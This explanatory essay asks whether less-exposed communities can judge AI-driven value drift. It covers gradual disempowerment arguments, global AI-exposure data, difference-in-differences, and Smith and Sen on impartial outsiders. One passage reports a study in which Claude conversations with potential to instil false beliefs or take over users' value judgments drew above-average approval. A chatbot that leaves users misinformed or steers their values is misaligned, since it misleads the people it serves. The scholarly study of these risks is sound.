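# Outside cultures and less-exposed communities as judges of another society's value drift

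## Why would a society need outsiders to judge how its values have changed?

Societies change what they value, sometimes within one lifetime, and the people who judge the change are usually those who lived through it. But the change may have affected their judgment too. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have recently become interested in this problem because AI systems now select and produce a growing part of what people read, watch and discuss. One possible remedy is to ask people or groups who did not undergo the change. Whether these outsiders can judge better depends first on what is wrong with the society's own judgment.

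In an invented country, most adults have a few close friends, and nearly everyone thinks a life without close friends is a poor one. Then AI companions arrive. These are chat partners that remember everything, are never busy and never ask for help. Stories about human friendship hold people's attention a little less well than stories about companions, so recommendation systems show fewer of them. AI systems also write most of the stories. Nobody campaigns against friendship or discovers anything new about it. Thirty years later, the typical adult has a companion and no close friend, and in surveys a large majority approve of the change. Friendship as their grandparents knew it seems tiring to them, with its birthdays, grudges and owed favours, and they are glad to be rid of it.

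AI curation caused much of this change. The term covers AI systems' selection, ranking, recommendation and generation of what people read, watch, hear and discuss. The result is value drift, a change in what a society values that no one chose and that did not come from better reasons or information. No one decided that the country should stop prizing friends, even though each person chose a companion. Drift is not always for the worse, and it can happen without AI, as the economist Robin Hanson thinks it does, badly, in modern culture. An old woman who complains that the country now cares about the wrong things is giving a loss verdict, the judgment that a society's values are worse after a change than before it. The majority's contentment is self-endorsement, a changed society's approval of its change by the standards that the change produced.

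### How culture could come loose from the people who carry it

The best-known argument that AI could cause such drift on a large scale, first circulated in January 2025, comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they could not run without human participation, and that this tie weakens once machines can take over people's roles and perform them more competitively.

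The argument about culture starts from evolutionary theory, which treats beliefs, customs, songs and stories as variants that people copy with alterations and that compete to spread. The ones that spread well become common, whether or not they are true or good for anyone. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. A creed whose followers starved or raised no children disappeared unless it kept gaining new followers, so the most destructive variants tended to die out with the groups that held them. AI weakens this dependence because machines can now produce variants and select which ones people encounter. A variant may then flourish regardless of its effect on the people exposed to it. Machines also try out variants far faster than people can pass them on, which leaves a society less time to develop habits of resistance.

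Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls the protection given by culture's old dependence on people a "weak but real guardrail". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the original paper, praises the point that cultural evolution has so far kept to forms of culture that leave humans economically productive, and thus alive. But slaveholding societies also met that condition for centuries, so the argument doesn't show that culture used to be good for people. It supports the more modest claim that the need for people was one of the few limits on how bad a culture could get, and that this need is shrinking.

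All of this can happen without a manipulator. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that try to raise vaccination rates and, in doing so, change attitudes to medical authority and collective responsibility. It also describes moderation software that reduces harmful quarrels but also the disagreements that produce new ideas, so that the culture leans towards consensus. These are conjectures about side effects, not measurements, but they show how values could change without anyone choosing it. Sahoo describes another route, which closely matches the invented country. People form and test their values in conversation, and when their companions, therapists and debating partners are AI systems, that testing loses its connection to other people's experience.

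Kulveit and colleagues admit that a change of this kind would be hard to detect, because culture shapes the preferences people would use to assess it, and many of the systems one would want to measure lack external reference points. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem and builds an argument on it. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but a shift in what they find meaningful or worth protecting gives no comparable signal, because they experience it as a change in what they want. Sahoo concludes that remedies that wait for the public to object (consultations, boycotts, elections) are insufficient, and proposes rules and citizen assemblies that would act beforehand.

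This is probably too strong. Sahoo, whose closest precedent is social media, accuses its recommendation systems of radicalising politics and eroding trust, and critics saw those effects without much difficulty. Drift seems to be hidden only to a degree, and more so as time passes. While a change is under way, many people still hold the older values and can object on those grounds. There is little complaint in the invented country because, after thirty years, few of those people are left.

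### Judging a change by its own results

When a society asks whether its new values are better than its old ones, it judges by the new ones. Nearly any settled set of values ranks above its rivals when judged by its own standards, so the answer will nearly always be yes.

A society's approval of its own change is weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a society would approve of a good change 95 times in 100 and of a bad one 90 times in 100. Someone who initially thought gain and loss equally likely should, on learning that the society approves, raise the probability of a gain from 50 percent to a little over 51. Disapproval would be stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely after a bad change as after a good one (10 in 100 against 5). It would raise the probability of a loss to 67 percent. Asking the ancestors doesn't solve the problem. By V0 the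 change was a decline, so anyone could have predicted their verdict too without knowing anything about friendship.

But a society's approval of its own new values is not a sign of loss, since real moral progress produces the same approval. A country that abolished slavery approves of abolition by standards that abolition helped to form, and many of its slaveholding ancestors would have called the change ruinous. The fact that somebody shaped the new values is not suspicious in itself either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) collects cases in which institutions try to change preferences and regard this as repair. Public health bodies treat the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation, and feminist scholars decline to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when they formed under unequal power. On that view, the distorted values may have been those in V0.

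Asking how a change came about may not be enough to tell drift from a case like abolition. Abolition had arguments behind it, and drift by definition does not come from better reasons, but the members of the friendless country will have reasons too. They will say that companions gave the shy and the housebound what only the popular used to have, and they may well be right. But they will again use V1 to judge whether this gain outweighs what was lost. Sahoo adds that a community might, through a legitimate process, embrace AI in its culture to a degree that Sahoo's own measures would score as disempowerment. Sahoo would respect the choice but concedes that the tension has no clean resolution. If such a community knew what it was choosing, its change would not be drift, although it might look the same from a distance.

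There is some evidence on how approval behaves in individuals, though not in whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Anthropic's own researchers led the work, and two of the four authors had also written the gradual disempowerment paper. They used a language model to rate conversations for their potential to leave users with false beliefs, make the chatbot the judge of moral questions, or hand over to it actions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. However, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one or more of these outcomes.

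The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or a thumb down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average in conversations where the text suggested that users had actually taken on false beliefs, and in the December conversations most such users kept those beliefs and expressed no regret. Approval was well below average where the text suggested that users had acted or judged against their own values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later disowned them, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

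This is roughly what the V0 and V1 structure would predict. The people who disowned a message still had the standard they judged it by, while those whose picture of the world had shifted had nothing left to check it against. However, part of the contrast comes from the method, because the researchers identified harmful actions and judgments largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation seldom rate it positively. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Finally, a user's rating in the moment is very different from a country's settled approval of how it lives.

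### Would people not simply resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the gradual scenarios are insufficiently supported from the start. Jedlička examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds both technologically deterministic because in them technology advances by its own momentum and society gives way. In both scenarios, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, the public stays passive, and alarm at AI never leads to action that slows it.

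History suggests that a society whose values are drifting will produce its own critics, which would reduce the need for outside ones. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained and struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička also points to reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to win back a freedom that feels threatened.

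The best reply is that the weavers and screenwriters fought over their livelihoods, a kind of harm that Sahoo also expects people to notice. Reactance likewise requires people to feel that they are losing a freedom, and someone who has come to prefer an AI companion doesn't feel that. Jedlička allows that some people may accept AI intimacy as normal and prefer it to human relationships. He also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest begins, and thirty years of approval could easily fit within that period.

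The case for consulting outsiders requires much less than Kulveit and colleagues claim. It holds even if humanity keeps control of its institutions, as long as values change and the people who approve of the change judge it by the changed values. Jedlička's criticism still counts against the idea that a society would notice nothing. It gives good reason to expect dissenters, at least early on, inside an exposed society (one in which AI curation shapes much of what most people see and say), and their complaints partly check the majority's approval.

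### Judges and comparison groups

Outsiders could help in two ways. They could act as judges, hearing a description of the change and saying whether it was a loss. Or they could serve as a comparison group, like the untreated patients in a drug trial. A researcher would then ask people in both societies the same questions, such as whom they would call at three in the morning or what they hope for their children, without asking the outsiders to judge the change. Differences in the answers would suggest what AI curation has altered. A comparison group has to resemble the exposed society as it used to be and to have had less exposure, but its members do not have to be wise or well informed.

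A society may need an outside comparison because the standards it judges itself by can narrow along with its culture. Sahoo suggests scoring the diversity of AI-made culture by dividing its variety by the variety of the culture that people make themselves, with a maximum score of 1. (Variety here means Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how widely a distribution spreads over different kinds.) If AI output measures 2 bits and human output 4, the score is 0.5. If human culture then narrows to 2 bits under the influence of AI, the score rises to 1, even though the AI output is no more varied than before. Sahoo recognizes that the baseline may fall and asks for recalibration if it does, but that is hard without a record of the earlier variety or another culture that did not narrow.

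In his account of institutions, Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and histories differ. If he is right, researchers will have less-exposed societies to compare with for some time. But those laws and histories also shape values directly, and researchers cannot easily separate their influence from that of AI. Even a comparison that did separate them would show only how the societies differ and why. It could establish that the invented country gave up its friendships because of AI curation, but not whether the country should mind.

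Someone has to judge whether there was a loss, and a judge can have standing in three senses. Evidential standing is how much the judge's verdict should change our belief about whether the loss occurred. Moral standing is the right to criticise someone, which judges can lack because they are hypocritical or complicit, or because the matter doesn't concern them. Political standing is a claim to have one's verdict heard or acted on in a collective decision. A judge may have one without the others. For example, a neighbouring country that grew rich by selling the companions, but kept its own children away from them, would be in a poor position to reproach its customers. Its opinion of how the companions had affected those customers might still be very good evidence.

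## Which communities are less exposed to AI curation?

A less-exposed community is one whose culture AI curation has shaped less, whether because of choice, poverty, isolation or policy. One example is the neighbouring country that sold the companions but kept its own children away from them. Exposure is a matter of degree, and a community can be exposed in some ways but not others. The people of a country may hardly use chatbots but still spend their evenings on video feeds. A village without a phone signal may get its schoolbooks and pop songs from a city where AI systems help to write both.

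Researchers choosing a comparison group would want to know at least five things about it: how many of its members are online, how long they spend on feeds ordered by a recommendation system, how much they use chatbots, how much of their local press, radio and music AI systems write or rank, and how much they are exposed indirectly, through schools, trade, returning migrants and neighbours. Estimates by country exist for internet and chatbot use. Time on feeds, AI in local media and indirect exposure are harder to measure, and researchers mostly have to infer them from limited evidence.

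### Two billion people offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, leaving 2 billion offline (IT-Online, *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist*, 2026). The ITU usually counts anyone who has been online at least once in the last three months, so someone who borrows a phone once in January still counts as a user in March. It also revises its estimates after publication. It first put the number of users in 2025 at 6 billion (ITU, 2025) and later raised it to 6.1 billion, a correction about half as large as the growth it now reports for 2026.

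Internet use varies most with a country's income. In high-income countries 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Use is also higher in cities than in rural areas (82 percent against 63), among people aged 15 to 24 than among everyone else (86 against 74), and among men than women (79 against 74). A sample of people offline would therefore be poorer, more rural and older than the people it was meant to check, with a higher proportion of women.

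Few people who are offline live out of reach of a mobile network. Bika (2026) reports in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off* that about 97 percent of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G signal. If at most 3 percent lack a signal and 24 percent are offline, at least seven in eight of the people offline live where others can connect. Many cannot afford to connect. In the least developed countries, the median price of a data package is 6.1 percent of average income. But their shopkeepers, teachers and relatives may well have phones, so people offline are normally exposed to AI curation indirectly.

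The ITU figures are only a rough guide to time spent on feeds. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. Since video takes far more data than text, this suggests that people in poor countries watch less of it, but how much less is unclear. The figures could understate the gap because they leave out home broadband, which is more common in rich countries, or overstate it because a cheap phone playing low-resolution video uses less data per hour.

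### Counting the users of chatbots

The widest count of AI use comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool during a given period. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that the share in the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8 percent worldwide, with 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 28.8 percent across the Global North and 16.2 percent across the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the shares a year earlier as 22.9 percent in the North and 13.1 percent in the South. Use is rising in the South, though more slowly than in the North, so any comparison group drawn from the South will be useful only for a limited time.

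AI use rises with national wealth. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access, because their main languages are "low-resource", meaning that developers have little text in them to train models on. Any protection this gives is weakening as models learn more languages. In Laos, the share of users grew by 31 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

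Microsoft builds these estimates from usage data for its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that the data come mainly from Windows computers, capture Apple devices only in part, and lack consolidated figures for Russia, Iran and China. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026), the measure counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once, so it does not distinguish a single visit from nightly use.

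For the study of values, the more serious gap is that the measure ignores recommendation feeds. Microsoft's report for the first quarter puts internet access in the Global South at 65.7 percent and use of generative AI at 15.4 percent. So roughly half the population is online but doesn't use these tools, and recommendation systems may still choose much of what these people watch. The same report cites a survey that ranked Southeast Asians among the world's heaviest consumers of short-form video. Judged by chatbot use alone, several Southeast Asian countries would look like good comparison groups for a heavily exposed society, but they might be very poor ones.

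Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49 percent of Americans use chatbots and 24 percent use them every day. In the summer of 2024, 33 percent used them, though Pew notes that the earlier survey worded the question differently. In the 2026 survey, one in ten turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and only 4 percent for companionship.

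Microsoft's estimate for the United States in the first quarter of 2026 was 31.3 percent, nearly 18 points lower than Pew's. Age does not explain the gap, because Pew's sample includes people over 64, who use chatbots least. Pew asks adults whether they ever use a chatbot, while Microsoft infers use within a three-month period from its data. A researcher who compared a survey figure for the exposed society with a Microsoft figure for the other society could therefore find a difference in exposure where none exists.

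Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbot use ranges from 66 percent among those under 30 to 23 percent among those aged 65 and over. People who don't use chatbots still encounter AI in search results, customer service and the news. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 36 percent said that they interact with AI at least several times a day. The true share is probably higher, because people can report only what they notice, and few would think to mention the system that recommends their music.

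### Five kinds of candidate

Hardly any group has low exposure in every respect, and the reasons for a group's low exposure matter as much as how low it is. The table compares the main candidates.

| Group | Why exposure is low | What else sets it apart | Does it know the exposed society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People offline through poverty | Phones and data cost too much; electricity or digital skills are lacking | Income, schooling, rural life, age, reliance on kin and neighbours | Patchily, through radio, television and relatives who have moved away |
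| Communities that restrict technology on religious grounds | Congregations or clergy limit phones, television or the internet | Doctrine, separate schooling, departure of members who dislike the rules | Fairly well, through work, trade and former members |
| Indigenous peoples in voluntary isolation | They avoid sustained contact with outsiders | Small numbers, their own languages and livelihoods, often a memory of violence or epidemics | Hardly at all |
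| Countries with closed or separate platforms | Governments block foreign services, though domestic AI may be widespread | Censorship, official media, the risk of speaking freely | Partly, through filtered news and travel |
| Abstainers inside exposed societies | Age, distrust or lack of interest; indirect exposure stays high | Older on average, and partly self-selected for their values | Very well, because they live in it |

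The groups least exposed to AI curation tend to know little about the society in question, while those who know it best have lived under its influence for years. Peoples in voluntary isolation are the extreme case. They would be the cleanest comparison group, but surveying them would be unethical because an ordinary cold can kill people who have never been exposed to the virus. They are also a small minority of Indigenous peoples. Others use the internet, including the Marubo of the Brazilian Amazon, who now have satellite access.

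A country that shuts out American platforms may still be heavily exposed to AI curation through its own recommendation feeds and chatbots, and China has many of both. Microsoft estimated Chinese use of generative AI at 16.4 percent in early 2026, which would make the country look less exposed than most of Europe, but earlier official Chinese statistics gave a much higher figure. China may be better described as differently exposed, because its feeds have different owners and follow different rules. Studying it could help show the effects of those owners and rules, but not what life without AI curation would have been like. North Korea, where few people can reach the global internet, comes closer to low exposure, but its government controls nearly everything else people read.

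Many religious communities have the advantage of having chosen to limit their exposure with some knowledge of the alternative. Amish congregations in North America, for instance, decide which technologies their members may own. Individual abstainers also made a choice, though the term applies only loosely to people such as an 80-year-old man who has never seen a reason to use the technology.

### Low exposure is not neutrality

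Every community gets its values from somewhere, and the causes that keep AI out often also shape those values. So no less-exposed community can serve as a sample of what people would value if no one had tampered with them.

Communities with little exposure to AI curation may still have their judgments shaped by other influences. Suppose that people in a poor village without the internet say that life without close friends is hardly worth living. They might have an insight that richer people have lost. Or they might value friends so highly only because they have no bank or nursery and rely on friends for loans, childcare and help with the harvest, without which a household could go hungry. In a devout community, members may value close ties because their clergy praise them, and the clergy have reason to, since those ties hold the congregation together and keep the clergy in charge. In a closed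 country, the censor who blocks foreign platforms also decides what citizens hear about foreigners, so citizens who call foreigners lonely and decadent may be repeating what they heard on the news. An American of 75 who has never used a chatbot has perhaps watched television for sixty years, and that may have shaped her views too.

Comparisons between communities with more and less exposure to AI can be confounded, which means that another cause differs between the groups and also affects the outcome, so its influence gets mixed with that of exposure. Choosing the right groups partly solves this. If a community has little AI because models handle its language badly, or because an undersea cable arrived three years late, its members didn't have to value human company to stay unexposed. That makes it a better comparison group than a community that chose to abstain. People who already cared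 most about human company may have been the first to refuse an AI companion, in which case their values would explain their low exposure rather than result from it.

Another problem with communities that have strict rules is that people leave them. In a hypothetical congregation of 1,000 adults, 800 would rather confide in a person and 200 in a machine. The rules forbid machines, and over a generation 100 of the 200 move to the city while all of the 800 stay. The share who prefer a person rises from 80 percent to 89 percent (800 of 900), although nobody has changed their mind. A visitor might conclude that life without AI had deepened the congregation's attachment to human friendship, when the share rose only because half of those who preferred machines had left. One correction is to follow all 1,000 original members and count those who leave as part of the community where they began. This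 takes time, money and a way to contact the people who have left.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Many of these differences between groups are long-standing. If the poor village has always valued friendship more than the city has, that difference is not evidence about AI. Researchers can still compare how much each society has changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. To do this, they need to ask both societies the same question before and after AI curation spreads in one of them. The figures in this invented example are the shares of adults who would confide in a person rather than a machine.

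| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed society | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Less-exposed society | 78% | 70% | −8 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −22 points |

The share in the exposed society fell from 80 percent to 50, but the share in the less-exposed society also fell, by 8 points, perhaps because families everywhere were getting smaller. Under this method, those 8 points are the change that would have happened anyway, so the exposed society would have fallen to 72 percent without the extra exposure. The estimated effect of that exposure is the remaining 22 points. A before-and-after comparison in the exposed society alone would attribute all 30 points to AI curation.

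The comparison assumes that the two societies would have changed alike without AI curation. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe how the exposed society would have changed without it. The assumption is more believable if earlier surveys show the two shares moving together for twenty years before the companions arrived, though something new could still have affected only one society. For example, young people in the exposed society might have been leaving their home towns for work in those same years, and the loss of old friends might have lowered its share by 10 points more than the other society's even without AI. The effect of AI curation would then be 12 points, not 22.

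"Alike" can mean either losing the same number of points or losing the same fraction of the starting share. If the less-exposed society had begun at 39 percent and fallen to 35, it would have lost 4 points, or about a tenth of its starting share. The effect of AI is then 26 points if the exposed society would also have lost 4 points without AI, but about 22 if it would have lost a tenth of its starting share. The choice makes little difference in the example above because the two societies began close together.

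Indirect exposure also biases the result. If 5 of the 8 points in the less-exposed society came from AI culture arriving through migrants and schools, only 3 points would have happened anyway, and the full effect in the exposed society was 27 points. The 22-point difference measures the effect of the additional exposure. Indirect exposure can also bias the result in the other direction, when a community sees what is happening next door and tightens its rules in alarm. Its attachment to human confidants then stays stronger than it would have if left alone, and subtracting its change overstates the effect of AI.

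People who have never used a chatbot have to imagine confiding in one, so their answers to the question may reflect robot films more than their views on friendship. It would be safer to ask whom people last told about a serious worry.

Even after these corrections, a 22-point effect isn't necessarily a loss. The people who moved may have stopped confiding in relatives who gossiped and found a discreet listener, or they may have lost the patience to listen to one another. The table would be the same in either case. It would not be enough to establish value drift either, since people who switched because they had learned that machines gave better advice would have changed for a good reason. The same subtraction, applied to the share of parents who think it right to beat their children, could also give 22 points, which most readers would call progress.

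## Why would an outsider's verdict be evidence of loss?

Surveys can show that AI curation has changed what people value, but someone still has to judge whether the change was a loss. People who hold the new values will nearly always approve of them. The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith made an early case for asking people from elsewhere in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He wanted to explain why whole nations see nothing wrong with practices that horrify strangers, and his main example was the killing of unwanted babies in ancient Greece.

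### How people stop noticing their own customs

Smith starts with taste. A coat lasts about a year, so everyone has seen fashions in coats change, and people readily admit that they liked the cut of five years ago mostly out of habit. Buildings and poems last for generations. Few people see taste in them change much, and few know distant countries well enough to compare, so most believe that their preferences in architecture rest on reason and nature. On this account, habit is hardest to notice where taste changes slowly, and a change that takes thirty years is slow compared with changes in coats.

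Moral judgment is open to the same influence. Smith writes that in almost all the Greek states, parents could abandon an inconvenient newborn to hunger or wild animals without being blamed. He supposes that the practice began among people so poor that a parent often could not feed both himself and a child. Later generations grew up with it and kept it after the poverty had gone, until prosperous Athenians were abandoning infants merely for convenience. By then even the philosophers defended it, with what Smith calls "far-fetched considerations of public utility". He accuses Aristotle of recommending it to magistrates and Plato of never condemning it.

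Here a value failed to change when circumstances did, so this is not value drift in the strict sense. But the Athenians had the same problem as the invented country that gave up friendship, because they judged a practice by standards they had acquired while growing up with it. Philosophical training didn't help them, and may have hurt by giving them arguments for what their neighbours were already doing.

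Smith was raised in Christian Europe, which had condemned infanticide for more than a thousand years, so a reader may wonder why his upbringing should count for more than Aristotle's. One reason is that he did not condemn every case equally. He thought infanticide much more pardonable among the very poor, where keeping the child might mean that parent and child both starved, and he blamed the Athenians because they had no such excuse. If he had only been repeating what he was taught, he would have condemned the two cases equally.

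Smith also thought there were limits to what custom could corrupt. He argued that it distorts people's judgment of particular practices far more than their judgment of general conduct, because a society whose members usually treated one another as Athenians treated unwanted infants could not survive. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that culture's need for living human hosts kept its most destructive variants in check. If they are right that AI weakens this need, the limit Smith described also weakens, and a society's general character could go further wrong than he believed possible.

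### Impartiality within a group

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen took up Smith's example in a 2002 article, "Open and Closed Impartiality", and in his book *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Sen calls a procedure for impartial judgment closed if only members of the group whose arrangements are being judged take part, and open if it also draws on outsiders. His main target is the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, gifted or not.

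The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but it leaves them with the beliefs everyone around them shares. Behind it, citizens of the friendless country would not know whether they were shy or popular, whether they owned shares in a companion company, or even what their own idea of a good life was. But they would still reason from what their whole country takes for granted about human beings, for instance that friends wear people out and companions don't.

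Sen calls this weakness procedural parochialism. The procedure removes members' individual biases but keeps the bias they share. Of his three charges against closed procedures, this one bears most directly on value drift, since drift changes nearly everyone's standards at once.

Another charge, exclusionary neglect, concerns outsiders affected by the group's decisions. If the friendless country exports its companions, its neighbours have an interest in the matter and perhaps a claim to be heard. But that claim is one of political standing, and a change can harm neighbours badly without making them good judges of whether the people who changed are worse off. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen’s account* (Bréban and Gilardone, 2020) quotes a passage in which Sen gives two separate reasons for listening to outsiders: to take account of their interests and to avoid getting trapped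 in local prejudice. Only the second is a reason to treat their verdict as evidence of loss.

The remaining charge, inclusionary incoherence, is more technical. Riley, in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, traces it to a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's identity problem. Decisions about how to organise a society affect who will be born into it, so if the members are to decide, nobody can say who the members are until they have decided. Companions could cause this problem directly by changing who has children with whom. A similar problem arises even if the members stay the same people, because AI curation changes what they value. The advice to let the members judge doesn't settle whether they should judge by their values before or after that change.

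Rawls's defenders include Riley and Elmore. In *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025), Elmore argues that Sen is wrong to treat the choice behind the veil in isolation. Rawls also expects citizens to justify laws with reasons that others could accept (public reason), and to keep adjusting their principles and particular judgments until the two fit together (reflective equilibrium). Elmore argues that both practices leave plenty of room for openness to outside views.

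Even if Elmore is right about Rawls, the difficulty with value drift remains. Reflective equilibrium starts from judgments that people already make with confidence, and in the friendless country those judgments have changed. Its citizens could listen to a foreigner's praise of friendship with an open mind and still reject it because it fits badly with everything else they now believe. Sen's procedure has the same weakness when the changed society does the weighing. But an outsider's verdict can be good evidence even if it persuades nobody in the society being judged.

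### Why unanimity inside a society proves little

Sen explains how a whole society can be honestly mistaken. Mei writes in *Are Reasons Enough?* that an observation is positionally objective, in Sen's sense, if anyone in the same position would make it. Bréban and Gilardone discuss Sen's example of a country that discourages women from studying science. Its people see few successful women scientists, and a visitor who looked only at that country would see the same. Many of its people conclude that women have less talent for science. Sen calls such a belief an objective illusion because it is false, yet a person in that position would be expected to hold it. Evidence from countries where girls get a proper scientific education can correct it.

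The contentment of the friendless country may be partly an illusion of this kind. Anyone who grew up there would find friendship tiring, because nobody has any practice at it. Agreement among millions of them adds little evidence, since they all lack that practice. A country where people have both companions and friends could show whether friendship is tiring in itself or only for beginners. Sen makes a similar point about the Greeks. He blames their defence of infanticide partly on their not knowing about societies that ruled it out and did not "crumble into chaos and crisis as a result".

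However, no number of foreign examples can settle whether friendship is worth the effort, because that is at least partly a question of value, whereas whether women can do physics is a question of fact. Mei raises a related objection, drawing on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. He argues that people's deepest convictions come from long traditions and lose much of their meaning when people have to restate them as reasons that strangers will accept. Two sides can agree on the reasons and still disagree as much as before. Meaning could be lost in the same way when researchers collect verdicts from outsiders. A villager who says that a man without friends is already dead may be talking about ancestors, burial and the duty to mourn, but an interviewer may record only a preference for human company.

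An outsider who lives in the society would have less trouble with translation. In 1908 the German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote about the stranger, meaning someone who arrives from elsewhere and stays. He thought strangers could judge more objectively than natives because they had fewer ties, and he mentioned Italian cities that brought in judges from outside because every local man was involved in some family or party quarrel. But those judges were free only of the local quarrels and still shared the beliefs common to Italians of their time. A stranger's independence may also not last long, since someone who moves to the friendless country will be watching its feeds by the first evening.

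### Imagined spectators and real ones

Smith's best-known outsider is the impartial spectator, an imaginary observer with nothing at stake. He thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how this observer would feel about it. Golemboski (2018), in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator*, argues that the figure cannot free anyone from local prejudice, because people learn how to imagine it from their neighbours' approval and disapproval. He gives the case of a slave in Virginia before the Civil War whose owner punishes him for refusing to work. A disinterested Virginian of the time would probably have sided with the owner, since he took slavery for granted. The Athenians presumably consulted their consciences too, but Athens had shaped those consciences.

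Golemboski's remedy is to study several moral outlooks, including those of other countries, past ages and minorities at home, and to draw on them when a custom itself is in question. He admits that this helps less where many cultures share the same injustice. According to Smith, for example, nearly all the Greek states allowed infanticide, so an Athenian who asked a Spartan about it would probably have heard his own opinion again. He would have done better to ask an Egyptian, if the Greek geographer Strabo was right that Egyptians raised every child born to them.

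Bréban and Gilardone agree that Sen's spectator differs from the one in Smith's theory of conscience. Sen's spectators are real people taking part in public argument, and they correspond to the actual onlooker, whom Smith called the "man without" as opposed to the "man within". Smith thought that conscience needs such onlookers. He observed that in wartime citizens hear only from people who share their hatreds, while the neutral nations, the only impartial observers, are so far away that they are "almost quite out of sight". As a result, governments break the laws of nations and their own citizens hardly mind.

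On this reading, a spectator does not have to be right. Sen wants many spectators whose experience, beliefs and even prejudices differ from the group's, because each may notice something the group has stopped noticing. They contribute to the argument without settling it. This largely answers Golemboski's objection as it applies to evidence. The real outsider was also shaped by an upbringing, but a different one, and a prejudice that insiders do not share is less likely to hide the same mistake.

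Sen doesn't make clear why hearing from outsiders would change anyone's mind. Bréban and Gilardone think that real onlookers can make people more impartial only by changing how they judge themselves, and that Sen neglects this "man within". They fill the gap with Smith's account of sympathy, by which Smith meant a match between two people's feelings. An observer imagines being the other person, in that person's circumstances, and approves if the feeling this produces matches the other person's. The person being observed also imagines how she looks to the observer, and if she finds his reaction reasonable, she begins to share it. Smith's example is a distressed man who grows calmer when an acquaintance comes into the room, because he starts to see his trouble as the acquaintance sees it.

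Bréban and Gilardone think that an Athenian who met a foreigner horrified by infanticide would probably have seen the practice from the foreigner's point of view and rejected it. This is a guess, and Fraser (2012), in *Distant voices*, questions how much the impartial spectator could achieve in a case like infanticide. He worries that Sen's approach would let entrenched beliefs stand alongside criticism without really challenging them.

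Sympathy may improve the quality of the outsider's verdict more than its influence. A villager who hears that people in some country have no friends, and says "how awful", has reacted only to a phrase. Suppose she first imagines being a shy widower there, whose companion remembers his wife's name and asks about her on the anniversary of her death. If she still thinks the country has lost something, she has at least considered what can be said for the change. She may still misunderstand the widower, as people who have not lived through a change often do.

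Another criticism is that Sen lets in too many judges. Clare and Horn, whose 2010 paper Bréban and Gilardone discuss, complain that open impartiality requires people to listen to every perspective, relevant or not, and so offers no usable alternative to Rawls. Bréban and Gilardone reply that who should take part depends on the question the group is trying to answer. The complaint has some force against a political procedure, since hearings take time and someone has to decide whom to include. It matters less when outside opinions are used as evidence, because no one has to give them all equal weight.

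### How far a verdict should change our minds

A verdict of loss is evidence of a loss only if the verdict is more likely when there was a loss than when there was none. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict if there was a loss divided by its probability if there was not. Multiplying the prior odds of a loss by this ratio gives the new odds. The table shows this calculation for several invented judges, starting each time from a probability of 0.50 (odds of 1 to 1).

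| Judge and verdict | Probability if there was a loss | Probability if there was none | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider approves | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Outsider says "loss" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Same outsider says "no loss" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Outsider who condemns everything unfamiliar says "loss" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |

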